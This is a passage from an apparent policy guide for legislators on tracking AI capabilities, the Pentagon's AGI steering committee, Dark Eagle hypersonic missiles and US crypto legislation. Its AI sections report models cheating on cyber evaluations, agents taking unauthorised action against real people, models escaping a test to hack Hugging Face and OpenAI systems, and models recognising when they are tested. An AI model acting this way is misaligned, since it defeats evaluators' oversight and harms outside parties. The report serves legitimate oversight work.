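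| Expert forecasts | Informed opinion about dates and odds | Anyone who can find experts | The result depends on which experts answer, and what they stand to gain |

Benchmarks are the cheapest way to track AI progress, but they go out of date the fastest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses hacking puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could finish the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Once the best models solve nearly everything, the score no longer shows which is stronger or how fast they are improving. Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations,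 so a committee should ask whether anyone read the test records or only counted the passes.

Task length is easier for a non-specialist to picture. METR, a research organisation that measures how independently AI can work, finds the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds about half the time. Hammond told the subcommittee that this length had been doubling every four to seven months and stood at two hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. He expected it to reach a full working day in eight to 14 months, between May and November 2026. This forecast was, if anything, cautious, because in April AISI described Mythos Preview doing cyberattack work that would take professionals days, although hacking is a different kind of task and the model often failed.

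Estimates of how long a task an AI model can handle depend on the success rate and computing budget used in the test. A model that completes eight-hour tasks half the time may be reliable only on much shorter ones, but a legislator who hears "eight hours" will probably imagine an employee who usually finishes. AISI found that raising the computing budget changed how capable models seemed and how fast they appeared to improve. Estimates of the trend have also changed quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut that to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend too. Task length would nearly triple in a year at the older rate and grow nearly sixfold at the newer one, so a committee planning around the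 older figure would have badly underestimated progress within a year.

Government security tests come closer to real harm. AISI builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. It spent five months on the hardest, called Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

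Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many qualifications to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and the network was small and unlike most real ones. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. These conditions made the job easier than a real attack on a well-run company. But a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could have improved the models' results, and AISI treats these results as a minimum. Readers who see only the headline will overrate the danger to a carefully defended bank, and those who see only the qualifications will underrate what a patient criminal could do with the same model.

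Different tests of the same model can also suggest different conclusions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing lab Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, but none in the top "Elite" class. This does not contradict AISI's result, since the targets were different, but a company's lobbyist could truthfully quote one figure and a campaigner the other.

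The share of AI research done by AI is probably the most important indicator, because AI that improves AI could make every other figure change faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI now writes almost all the code at the leading companies (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, posted on his nonprofit's blog). But code is only part of research, and people may still choose the experiments and decide which results to believe. The share a company reports can also be high or low depending on whether it counts lines of code, hours or decisions. Even a high share may speed up progress less than people expect. Hammond said that even fully automated research might have to wait for computing power, data and energy.

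Expert forecasts cover developments that nobody can measure yet. Kokotajlo put the chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey about the risk of humans losing control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents work or have worked at the Defense Department. They know how government makes decisions, but few of them are likely to have trained a model, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Forecasts also err in both directions. In September 2025, Hammond thought it plausible that "superintelligent" AI scientists and mathematicians would appear by the end of that year, which was too early. AISI's guess about Zero Energy was too late, even though AISI had more test data than almost any other public body.

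### Finding someone independent to measure

Only developers have full access to their AI systems, so a committee can usefully ask who else has access and on what terms. The strongest example of outside access is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023. It had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and has tested models jointly with AISI.

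Bodies like these are independent of the companies but not of ministers. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the trends report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which praised "huge strides" in safeguards in the same sentence that admitted testers could get round every system's safeguards. Members of Parliament should read the report itself. They should also oversee the institute, since testing has its own dangers. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

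Private testers have less access than their reports may suggest. Kokotajlo told senators that large groups of AI agents had gone rogue in several incidents, at least one of which seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. METR could investigate only one incident and had six days on the premises. He compared this to inspecting Jurassic Park after a death without being able to ask about the other escapes. In early August 2026 the US government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, but its scope is unclear, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

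A committee should record who ran and paid for each check, who chose the test, and whether the developer could have refused it or stopped publication. It should be especially wary of tests of behaviour, as opposed to ability. A model that completes a task in a test has shown that it can do the task, but one that behaves well may be doing so only because it is being tested. Kokotajlo said that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them. The models in the incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, had apparently had some safety training and got reasonable-looking scores on safety tests beforehand.

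### Dating the figures and deciding when to act

Because the figures change so quickly, each one should be reported with the date of the test (which may be months before publication), the model's name, the computing budget and whether the safeguards were on. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A committee could apply that rule to its own briefing papers, many of which would count as out of date.

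A date also helps legislatures plan ahead. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, by the middle of 2027 people may be able to download a model with the abilities of those in the December test, without the safeguards that a company can apply to its own service. That gives a legislature a rough deadline for dealing with the consequences, which it doesn't have for most technologies.

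Deciding what counts as alarming is much harder after the result is in, because by then everybody knows whom the decision will hurt. OpenAI has a threshold set in advance for its own models. It rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the response.

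In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government decide in advance at what point automated AI research would pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They find good evidence that companies are moving towards full automation of AI research, but they are less sure how much faster AI would then improve, or whether deliberately slowing it down would do more good than harm.

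A committee can start with a smaller step that needs no new law. It could agree, for example, that if a model beats a government test earlier than the testers predicted, members will get a closed briefing within two weeks and hold a hearing within two months. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy would have triggered this rule on 1 December. The rule should refer to a kind of test rather than a named one, because the testers will probably replace any named test within the year. Someone other than the developer must decide whether the condition has been met.

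### Section 1535 in practice

Rounds's bill had one Democratic co-sponsor, and AIP's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025) lists no action on it after its introduction. The idea advanced in the defence bill, which usually passes even when other bills stall. The Senate approved its version on 9 October 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiated the final text without a formal conference between the chambers, and the president signed it on 18 December.

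By the time the proposal became law, the panel had become the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and its job had grown. Rounds had asked for a strategy for adopting AGI, including new ways to pay for it, such as loans and purchase commitments. The law calls for a strategy for "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight", and for an assessment of whether people will be able to override the AI. It also adds a requirement to meet at least every three months. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services.

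Like the bill of July 2025, the law calls for the committee by 1 April 2026 and a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with a public unclassified version. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, closes the committee at the end of 2027. The law names the people and the dates, but it sets no measurements, requires no outside tester and does not specify which findings should lead to action.

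Whether the Pentagon formed the committee on time is not publicly known. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that it existed or had met, and none appears to have come out by early December. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce the committee or tell Congress. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own. It might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and its busy members may send deputies.

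On 3 March one senator, Jim Banks of Indiana, sent the defence secretary a long list of questions about Chinese AI, including how the United States would detect a secret project, and requested a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). On 14 May, shortly after the 60 days had run out, the Pentagon's chief AI officer appeared before a House armed services subcommittee. His written testimony (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026) covers military uses of AI, training and computing centres at length but does not mention AGI or the steering committee, of which he is a member by law. He may have discussed either in private or in answer to a question. Still, the subcommittee could have asked him a yes-or-no question that day, and any member can still ask it by letter.

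AI changed a good deal in the thirteen months between the president's signature and the report's due date. On the day of the signature, the British government published AISI's trends report, which showed that models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks and had completed their first expert-level task that year. In April, the month the Pentagon committee was due to be set up, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. By May a newer version had completed it in six of ten, along with AISI's other network simulation, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* noted that the jump made reliable forecasting difficult. The December result on Zero Energy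 came two months before the report was due.

Other parts of the government also moved ahead. On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its buying rules so that it could bring in the newest models quickly. That deadline falls about four months before the Pentagon's report on how to govern those models is due. In late September the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and a voluntary accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House AI task force adopted its charter in October. Congress now has to find out how these measures fit with its own steering committee, if there is one.

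Section 1533 of the same law, on testing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the creation of the responsible team. With the same requirement in section 1535, Congress would have known by the beginning of May whether the committee existed. Lawmakers can still have the findings updated during the eleven months between the report and the committee's end, when the law requires almost nothing.

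### What lawmakers heard

At the House subcommittee hearing of September 2025, the chairwoman, Nancy Mace, said that some experts thought AGI was a few years away and others thought it was decades away, if possible at all. Of the three witnesses, only Hammond devoted his opening statement to that question. He told members that every leading American AI company was trying to build AGI and superintelligence, and he urged the government to monitor the most advanced models in real time. The president of a trade association spoke mainly about products already on sale and asked Congress for a ten-year pause in enforcing state AI laws. A Brookings Institution scholar opened by saying that AI "is not the future; it is here." Both statements were reasonable, but they gave members little help in judging whether AGI was years or decades away.

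By the following year, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had reported a similar incident. In early September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Senator Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of advanced models. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency legislation would mean losing the race with China and wanted Congress to sit down with the leading AI executives. Anna Paulina Luna, a fellow House Republican, called for a special session.

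Kokotajlo made the fullest case for alarm on 30 September, before the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. The subject is an unusual one for that subcommittee, which illustrates how widely Congress has scattered its work on AI. He said Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate their own research. If they succeeded, he said, the people in charge would be like a board of directors for a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was happening. He expected serious problems to become harder to spot because models are learning to tell when they are being observed, researchers are losing the ability to follow models' reasoning by reading it, and AI good enough at hacking might hide the evidence.

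He asked for much more openness from the companies and for a cut in the share of computing power they spend on AI research, from about half to, for example, 10%. More openness would help Congress whether or not he is right about the rest. The case for the cut depends much more on his forecast, and cutting would have serious downsides if that forecast is wrong.

By early December several bills on the most advanced models were circulating, and lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to put into law.

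### The sceptics' case

Some lawmakers suspect that AI companies' warnings serve the companies' own interests. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes several House Republicans from the same September. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, saw "a false sense of urgency" and said that any executive who was truly frightened could stop the work at his own company. Brad Knott of North Carolina distrusted big businesses that use big government to suppress competition. President Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity "a HOAX".

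Knott's worry is sensible. A company with billions in revenue can meet expensive safety rules more easily than a start-up can, and a chief executive who says his product could end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which investors may like to hear. Fist and colleagues take the danger seriously, and one of their tests for any policy is that it should not concentrate power in a small set of companies. The accord that the companies signed in September also fits the suspicion to some extent, since it is voluntary.

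But self-interest does not make a warning false, and some of the evidence comes from people who do not sell AI. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, partly to speak freely. AISI may have some interest in finding dangers, since that is its job, but its hardest network held out for less time than it had publicly predicted. Jay Obernolte, another House Republican, saw the incidents as "warning shots" and wanted Congress to act soon. Downing's argument also overlooks competition. A company that stops alone may let a rival take the lead, so an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

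The other main objection is that AGI is too vague to legislate on, and that planning for it distracts from the AI that agencies already use. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* set out this dispute when Congress was about to pass section 1535. Supporters such as ARI, the advocacy group that published *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, wanted the Pentagon to plan early for AGI and for rivals' progress towards it. The sceptics are right that the term is vague, as its competing definitions show, and a law that put duties on companies once they had "achieved AGI" would mostly produce lawsuits. Their objection to planning is weaker, because a committee can ask, without ever using the term, whether a model can break into a defended network or run a research project unaided.

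Kokotajlo told the senators how to check whether the companies' talk of slowing down is sincere. If they do slow down, he said, the trend towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI will bend downwards, and everyone will be able to see that the talk was not a bid for favourable regulation. At the moment, hardly anyone outside the companies could see that change. A committee could ask each company every quarter what share of its computing power goes to AI research and how much of that research its models do, and have an outside auditor check the answers.

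## Tracking hypersonic weapons

An AI company can refuse to tell Congress how much of its research is done by its AI models. The makers of American hypersonic weapons have less freedom to refuse, because the government is their only customer and Congress funds every missile. But the Army, Navy and Air Force run the programmes and decide much of what stays secret, so members of Congress may see only part of the results.

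### What the money buys

A glide vehicle costs more than a ballistic warhead, and the extra money buys the ability to manoeuvre, which makes it hard for the defender to guess the target or aim an interceptor. Speed alone doesn't justify the price, because a glide vehicle reaches its target no sooner than a ballistic warhead would, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

Glide vehicles and cruise missiles require different spending. A glide vehicle needs a big rocket. The missile that the Army and Navy share is nearly four storeys tall, according to GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026), so Congress also has to pay for special trucks and for fitting new launch tubes into ships. A cruise missile is smaller, and a fighter aircraft can carry the one the Air Force is developing, but the missile's engine has to work at hypersonic speed for most of the flight.

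American hypersonic weapons also need to be more accurate than some of their rivals. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle carries a nuclear warhead, which can miss by a long way and still destroy its target. The American weapons carry conventional warheads, so a test that measures only range and speed leaves out accuracy, the hardest requirement to meet.

Members also need to know what the weapons are for. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) asked how Congress should judge funding requests when the Pentagon had not defined the missions. The Navy now plans to buy 224 missiles, but its officials told GAO that the number does not reflect a specific requirement. It came from modelling that used budget documents, factory capacity and talks with the military command that would use the missiles. Members cannot tell from this number how many missiles the Navy needs.

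### What a committee can check

Much of the evidence is public but spread over several documents. The most independent judgement comes from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983 so that someone other than the service buying a weapon would judge whether it works in combat. It reports every year to Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number.

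| What to check | Where to find it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests planned, held and passed | Test office reports, service announcements | Whether the missile flew from its real launcher, at a realistic target |
| Cost per missile | Budget papers, GAO | What the figure includes |
| Fielding dates | Old budget papers and testimony | Whether "fielded" means with missiles |
| Performance in combat conditions | Test office reports | Findings that appear only in a classified version |
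| Factory problems and delays | GAO's yearly weapons review | Information that is already months old |
| The programme's history | Congressional Research Service papers | Dates and figures that come from the services themselves |

GAO's review can be out of date by the time it is published. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) came out in July but gave the Army's earliest date for its first hypersonic battery as January to March 2026. Staff have to call the programme office for the current status.

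### Dark Eagle's dates

The Army began work on its Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, now called Dark Eagle, in 2019. A battery has four truck-drawn launchers with two missiles each, and a command post. This section draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026), Military Times' *US Army’s first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December* (2025) and reports from the test office, DOT&E, including *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*.

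| When | Plan or promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Deliver the first battery's equipment | Done two days early, without missiles |
| October 2021 | Flight test | The booster rocket failed, and officials called it a "no test" |
| June 2022 | Test of the whole missile | Reportedly failed |
| Autumn 2023 | Deliver the missiles, after three flight tests | The Army aborted several tests and missed the date |
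| Mid-2024 | Flight from a test stand in Hawaii | Succeeded |
| July–September 2024 | Flight from the Army's own launcher | Did not take place until December, when it succeeded |
| September 2025 | Field the battery | Missed |
| End of 2025 | Field the battery | Missed, with a new date of early 2026 |
| March 2026 | Field it "within a few weeks" | A flight test succeeded, but the battery was still incomplete in October |
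| November 2026 | | A general said the battery was "fully fielded" |

The Navy also flew the missile successfully in April 2025, using its own launch method. The missile has flown well four times since its early failures, so a member who knew only about the missed dates would underrate it. The Army's announcements, however, would have led members to think the battery was ready long before it was.

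Part of the trouble is that the Army has not made clear what it means by "fielded". On 17 December 2025 it announced that it had activated the first battery but did not disclose that the missiles were not ready, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army confirms further delay to deployment of Dark Eagle hypersonic missile*. When DefenseScoop asked about the 2025 target, the Army did not clarify whether it had meant to start or finish fielding by then. In comments that GAO published in July 2026, the Army referred to "the already fielded battery". In October its programme office said that training and maintenance work remained. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the programme, declared the battery ready in an interview on 19 November but would not give the date or place, according to UA.News' *US Army declares first hypersonic battery ready*.

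Even the missile deliveries are hard to follow. In October 2025 Lozano said that the first three missiles had reached the unit, but in March 2026 an Army official said that the battery would soon receive its "first operational" missiles. Perhaps the earlier ones did not count as operational. A committee could avoid this confusion by asking separately when the equipment arrived, when all eight missiles arrived, when the soldiers qualified to fire them, and when operational testing ended.

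### What one missile costs

Published prices per missile differ by a factor of more than four. Freedom Bunker's *Army Declares Dark Eagle Hypersonic Battery “Ready To Go” After Three Years* (2026) gives about $15 million. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency*, puts the current cost at roughly $39 million. GAO published the Navy's April 2026 estimate of $63 million to $71 million. Navy officials told GAO that some budget figures vary with whether they include items such as support equipment. The price also falls if the factory builds more missiles each year. GAO's figure is the best to use, since its auditors worked from the programme's own data, but a committee should ask for the figure every year under one fixed definition.

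In 2020 the Navy expected to spend a total of $31 billion over the life of the programme for 262 missiles. By 2024 it expected to spend $41 billion for 224. The cost per missile, including development and ship work, rose from about $118 million to $183 million. Officials admitted to GAO that the first estimate was optimistic because it assumed that nothing would go wrong in development or testing.

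Quantities need checking as well. Liang reports that the Army's latest budget papers plan for 4,500 missiles by 2031 at a total of $10.1 billion, or a little over $2 million each. GAO reports that the Army plans to spend more than $10 billion on 48 missiles and their ground equipment. The totals nearly match, so one of the quantities is probably a mistake. GAO's fits the Army's plan for three batteries, each with eight missiles and eight spares. Lockheed Martin's plant also could not come close to building 4,500. GAO found that it can make at most six or seven missiles a year and needs to reach 12 a year to stabilise production. At seven a year, 48 missiles would take almost seven years even if the Navy, which uses the same production line, took none.

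Some causes of the slow production are ordinary. Military officials told GAO that the work instructions read like engineering specifications, although many workers have recently left high school or vocational school. Kits arrive with parts missing, so workers borrow from other kits. The Army paid a consultant about $6 million to find out what was wrong, but the Navy, which manages the production line, did not fully accept the findings. The contract gives Lockheed control of its own manufacturing, and officials fear breaking the terms if they tell the company how to work. GAO recommended a single strategy for the more than $50 billion that the two services plan to spend, and the Pentagon agreed. The next step is for a committee to ask when the strategy will be finished.

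### What Congress did

Congress has kept funding Dark Eagle, the Army's hypersonic weapon. The Army requested about $1.28 billion for fiscal 2025, with $744 million for procurement and $538 million for research and testing, according to the 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's Dark Eagle paper. Congress appropriated $983 million for 2026, although the Army had by then missed its target dates in 2023 and September 2025. The request for 2027 is about $748 million. The House passed its version of the 2027 defence policy bill in July and a Senate committee approved another, but Congress had enacted neither that bill nor the defence spending bill when the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) appeared in September.

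In 2024 the House Armed Services Committee also told GAO to review the ships that will carry the Navy's missiles. GAO's review came out in July 2026 and is the best public account of the production problems. Two years is too long to wait for news of a factory that is behind schedule. The Congressional Research Service suggests that members could require more frequent updates from the Army.

Congress also caused some of the delay. It had not passed a budget on time, and the stopgap funding law made the Army order the third battery's launchers six months late. Navy officials told GAO that funding cuts had left them short of test missiles that might have made up for some of the failed tests. Cutting a late programme's budget may therefore delay it further. Withholding part of the money for new missiles until a named test takes place would do less damage, especially if the committee chose the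 test a year in advance.

### Buying before the tests are finished

DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 found too little data to judge whether Dark Eagle works in combat, whether soldiers can keep it working, or whether it would survive enemy attack. The office did not expect to have enough data until operational tests finish between January and March 2027. *Behind Dark Eagle* (Nelson, 2026) reports that the Army declared the battery ready before then and awarded a $2.7 billion contract for the programme on 31 March 2026.

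The testers worry most about lethality, the damage the weapon does when it arrives. Liang reports that officers told Hegseth the warhead weighs under 30 pounds, so accuracy matters a great deal. DOT&E noted in its fiscal 2024 report that it had recommended realistic targets in flight tests since 2021. A year after that report, the Navy was still looking for ways to include them, though it had used some in a ground test in 2024. If commanders do not know how much damage one missile does, they may fire two where one would be enough. That would double the cost of the attack and halve the number of targets that a battery of eight missiles can hit.

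These realistic flight tests were never scheduled, so nobody had to announce that they were missing, which made the gap harder to notice than a cancellation. The Army's overall test plan was also late. DOT&E recommended in 2021 that the Army write one and approved it in October 2025, two years after the Army had first planned to field the weapon. Committee staff could list every test the testers have recommended and record each year whether it was held, postponed or dropped.

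The Army has a reasonable case for moving fast. Its officials say that missile programmes usually take about ten years, and Dark Eagle had taken little more than five by late 2025, though no American company had built a hypersonic weapon before. Russia and China already have hypersonic weapons, and in April 2026 American commanders asked to send Dark Eagle to the Middle East for possible use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026). A commander in a war may sensibly prefer a partly tested missile to none. Soldiers can also find faults that engineers miss. However, GAO found that they played only a minimal part in the December 2024 test, so their views did not shape the changes that followed.

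Despite the haste, the programme has been slow. The Army and Navy stopped production while they dealt with problems found in flight tests, and the resulting backlog delayed the missiles further. GAO's wider review found that some weapons entered the Pentagon's five-year fast track with technology that needed more time. The Army's second battery will use a slightly modified missile that had not flown as of January 2026. Before paying for more of these missiles, members should ask whether the successful flight in March used the modified version.

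### What the services hide

There is also an argument for secrecy: an enemy that knew the missile's true range, accuracy and weaknesses could move its forces out of reach or build a better defence. The Army publicly gives Dark Eagle's range as 1,725 miles, but an officer has given a longer one, and TWZ's *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge* could not tell whether the official figure was deliberately low. A deliberately low figure may be useful for misleading an adversary, but it would also mislead voters and most outside experts.

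Some information has become harder to get. The Air Force now marks the numbers of hypersonic missiles it plans to buy as "controlled unclassified information", a label for unclassified material that agencies keep from the public. The Pentagon did not give a total for its 2027 hypersonic request, after requesting $6.9 billion for 2025 and $3.9 billion for 2026. DOT&E plans to classify its next full assessment of Dark Eagle. GAO found that flight tests and simulations show the missile can meet its minimum requirements for range and accuracy, but those requirements are classified.

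Members of Congress can ask for the withheld figures, subject to the rules on access to classified material, but they cannot easily discuss them in an open hearing, and outside analysts can no longer check them for mistakes. The Air Force has a much stronger case for withholding a missile's accuracy than for withholding how many missiles it wants Congress to buy, although a rival would like to know both. A committee could ask the Air Force to justify each figure that it used to publish and now withholds.

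Claims about Russia and China are even harder to check. China's deployment of the DF-17 missile, which can carry a glide vehicle, is well established, but other claims have much less evidence behind them. The Congressional Research Service cites a Russian military announcement as evidence that the first Avangard missiles had entered service, and a remark in which an American general "seemed to confirm" that a Chinese intercontinental missile could carry a nuclear glide vehicle. Analysts also disagree about who is ahead, since Russia and China have working systems but the United States is developing a wider range.

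These claims are the main reason for hurrying, and the services that make them also receive the money, so members should hear evidence from the intelligence agencies as well. They should ask whether a weapon is in service, has flown in a test or exists only in plans, and what it carries. A Russian nuclear glider is a serious threat, but it is not evidence that Russia has solved the accuracy problem that the United States is paying to solve.

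## Tracking cryptocurrencies

Private companies and volunteers run cryptocurrencies, and anyone with an internet connection can watch a stolen bitcoin move from one account to the next on a public ledger called a blockchain. But the blockchain identifies accounts, called wallets, by strings of characters instead of names. Exchanges, the companies where most people buy and store coins, also keep much of their customers' business in private databases. Congress has held hearings on cryptocurrencies since 2013 but still has not decided which regulator should supervise the exchanges.

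### From Bitcoin to the GENIUS Act

| When | What happened | Years since the previous step | Years since Bitcoin began |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | The Bitcoin network starts | | 0 |
| November 2013 | Senate committees hold the first hearings on virtual currencies | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| November 2022 | FTX, one of the largest exchanges, goes bankrupt | 9.0 | 13.9 |
| May 2024 | The House passes a bill to regulate crypto markets, which dies in the Senate | 1.5 | 15.4 |
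| July 2025 | The GENIUS Act, on stablecoins, becomes law | 1.2 | 16.5 |
| September 2026 | The Senate blocks the Clarity Act, the next bill to regulate crypto markets | 1.2 | 17.7 |
| December 2026 | Exchanges still have no federal law of their own | 0.2 | 17.9 |

The 2013 hearings came weeks after the FBI closed Silk Road, an online drug market whose customers paid in bitcoin. Officials told senators that virtual currencies had legitimate uses and that existing law could be used against criminals who dealt in them. That was a fair reading at the time, since the Treasury had told exchanges that March to follow the rules against money laundering. But no federal law set rules for how exchanges should protect their customers' money.

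Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, testified to the House Financial Services Committee in December 2021 as an expert on the industry. Eleven months later, FTX collapsed with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, much of which had gone to his trading firm. Nobody could have found this by reading a blockchain, because FTX recorded its customers' balances in its own database. The news site CoinDesk raised the alarm by publishing details of the trading firm's finances nine days before the bankruptcy.

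Congress passed the GENIUS Act 2.7 years after the exchange FTX collapsed, but the act covers companies that issue stablecoins, not exchanges. Four years after the collapse, Congress has yet to pass a law aimed at the kind of failure that harmed FTX's customers. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens. They must also publish their holdings every month, have an accounting firm examine each report, and be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order. The act takes effect by January 2027, more than 12 years after the first large stablecoin, Tether, appeared in 2014.

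### The market-structure bill

The Clarity Act was meant to fill that gap by dividing crypto between two regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) would supervise trading in coins such as bitcoin, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would keep authority over tokens that work like shares or other investments. The CFTC grew out of the regulation of farm futures, so the agriculture committees oversee it, while the banking and financial services committees oversee the SEC. A bill that covers both therefore has to satisfy two committees in each chamber. A separate bill on crypto taxes is before a fifth committee, House Ways and Means.

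The US House passed the Clarity Act by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own version in January 2026, and the Banking Committee approved another in May. On 15 September the bill won 49 votes in the full Senate, 11 short of the 60 it needed to proceed, as MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026) reports.

The defeat came from political disputes rather than difficulty with the technology, and a better-informed Senate would probably have had the same fight. Banks and crypto companies fought over whether customers could earn rewards for holding stablecoins, but the last obstacle was President Trump's own crypto business. Democrats wanted a clause to stop senior officials profiting from the industry, and the White House rejected any rule aimed at the president. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *CLARITY Act* (2026),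 the two sides broadly agreed on how to regulate the market, and the missing votes depended on the ethics clause. This fits political scientist Robert Cropf's argument in The Fulcrum's *Can Congress Govern Disruptive Technology?* that political will is the hardest part of governing new technology.

The SEC and CFTC have meanwhile gone ahead, jointly classifying 18 crypto assets, including bitcoin and ether, as commodities in March 2026. In October the CFTC proposed rules for exchanges that let ordinary customers trade with borrowed money. The SEC has also issued exemptions, but Lemmers (2026) points out in *SEC's 'Innovation Exemption' Isn't A Substitute For Legislation* that no new law defines where one agency's authority ends and the other's begins. A later commission could reverse much of what the agencies have done. Committees that failed to write the law can still ask both agencies for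 a list of every exemption, the reason for it and any complaints that followed.

The Clarity Act will die when this Congress ends on 3 January. Two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, said on 1 December that a new version with ethics rules could pass in 2027, according to The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026). Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen think progress is unlikely in the next two years and expect investigations of the Trump family's company, World Liberty Financial, instead.

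### The European Union's single law

The European Union regulates stablecoins and exchanges under one law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). Facebook's June 2019 announcement that it planned its own currency gave governments a reason to act quickly, and the European Commission proposed MiCA about 15 months later. The regulation entered into force in June 2023, 14.5 years after Bitcoin began, and applied in full from the end of 2024. The EU had rules for exchanges in effect before the United States passed its stablecoin law.

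Under MiCA, an exchange needs a licence from one national regulator, which lets it serve the whole EU. It must keep customers' coins separate from its own and repay customers the market value of any it loses through its own fault. The EU moved faster partly because the Commission wrote the draft and a single committee led the work in the European Parliament. MiCA requires the Commission to report to Parliament by mid-2027 on how the rules are working.

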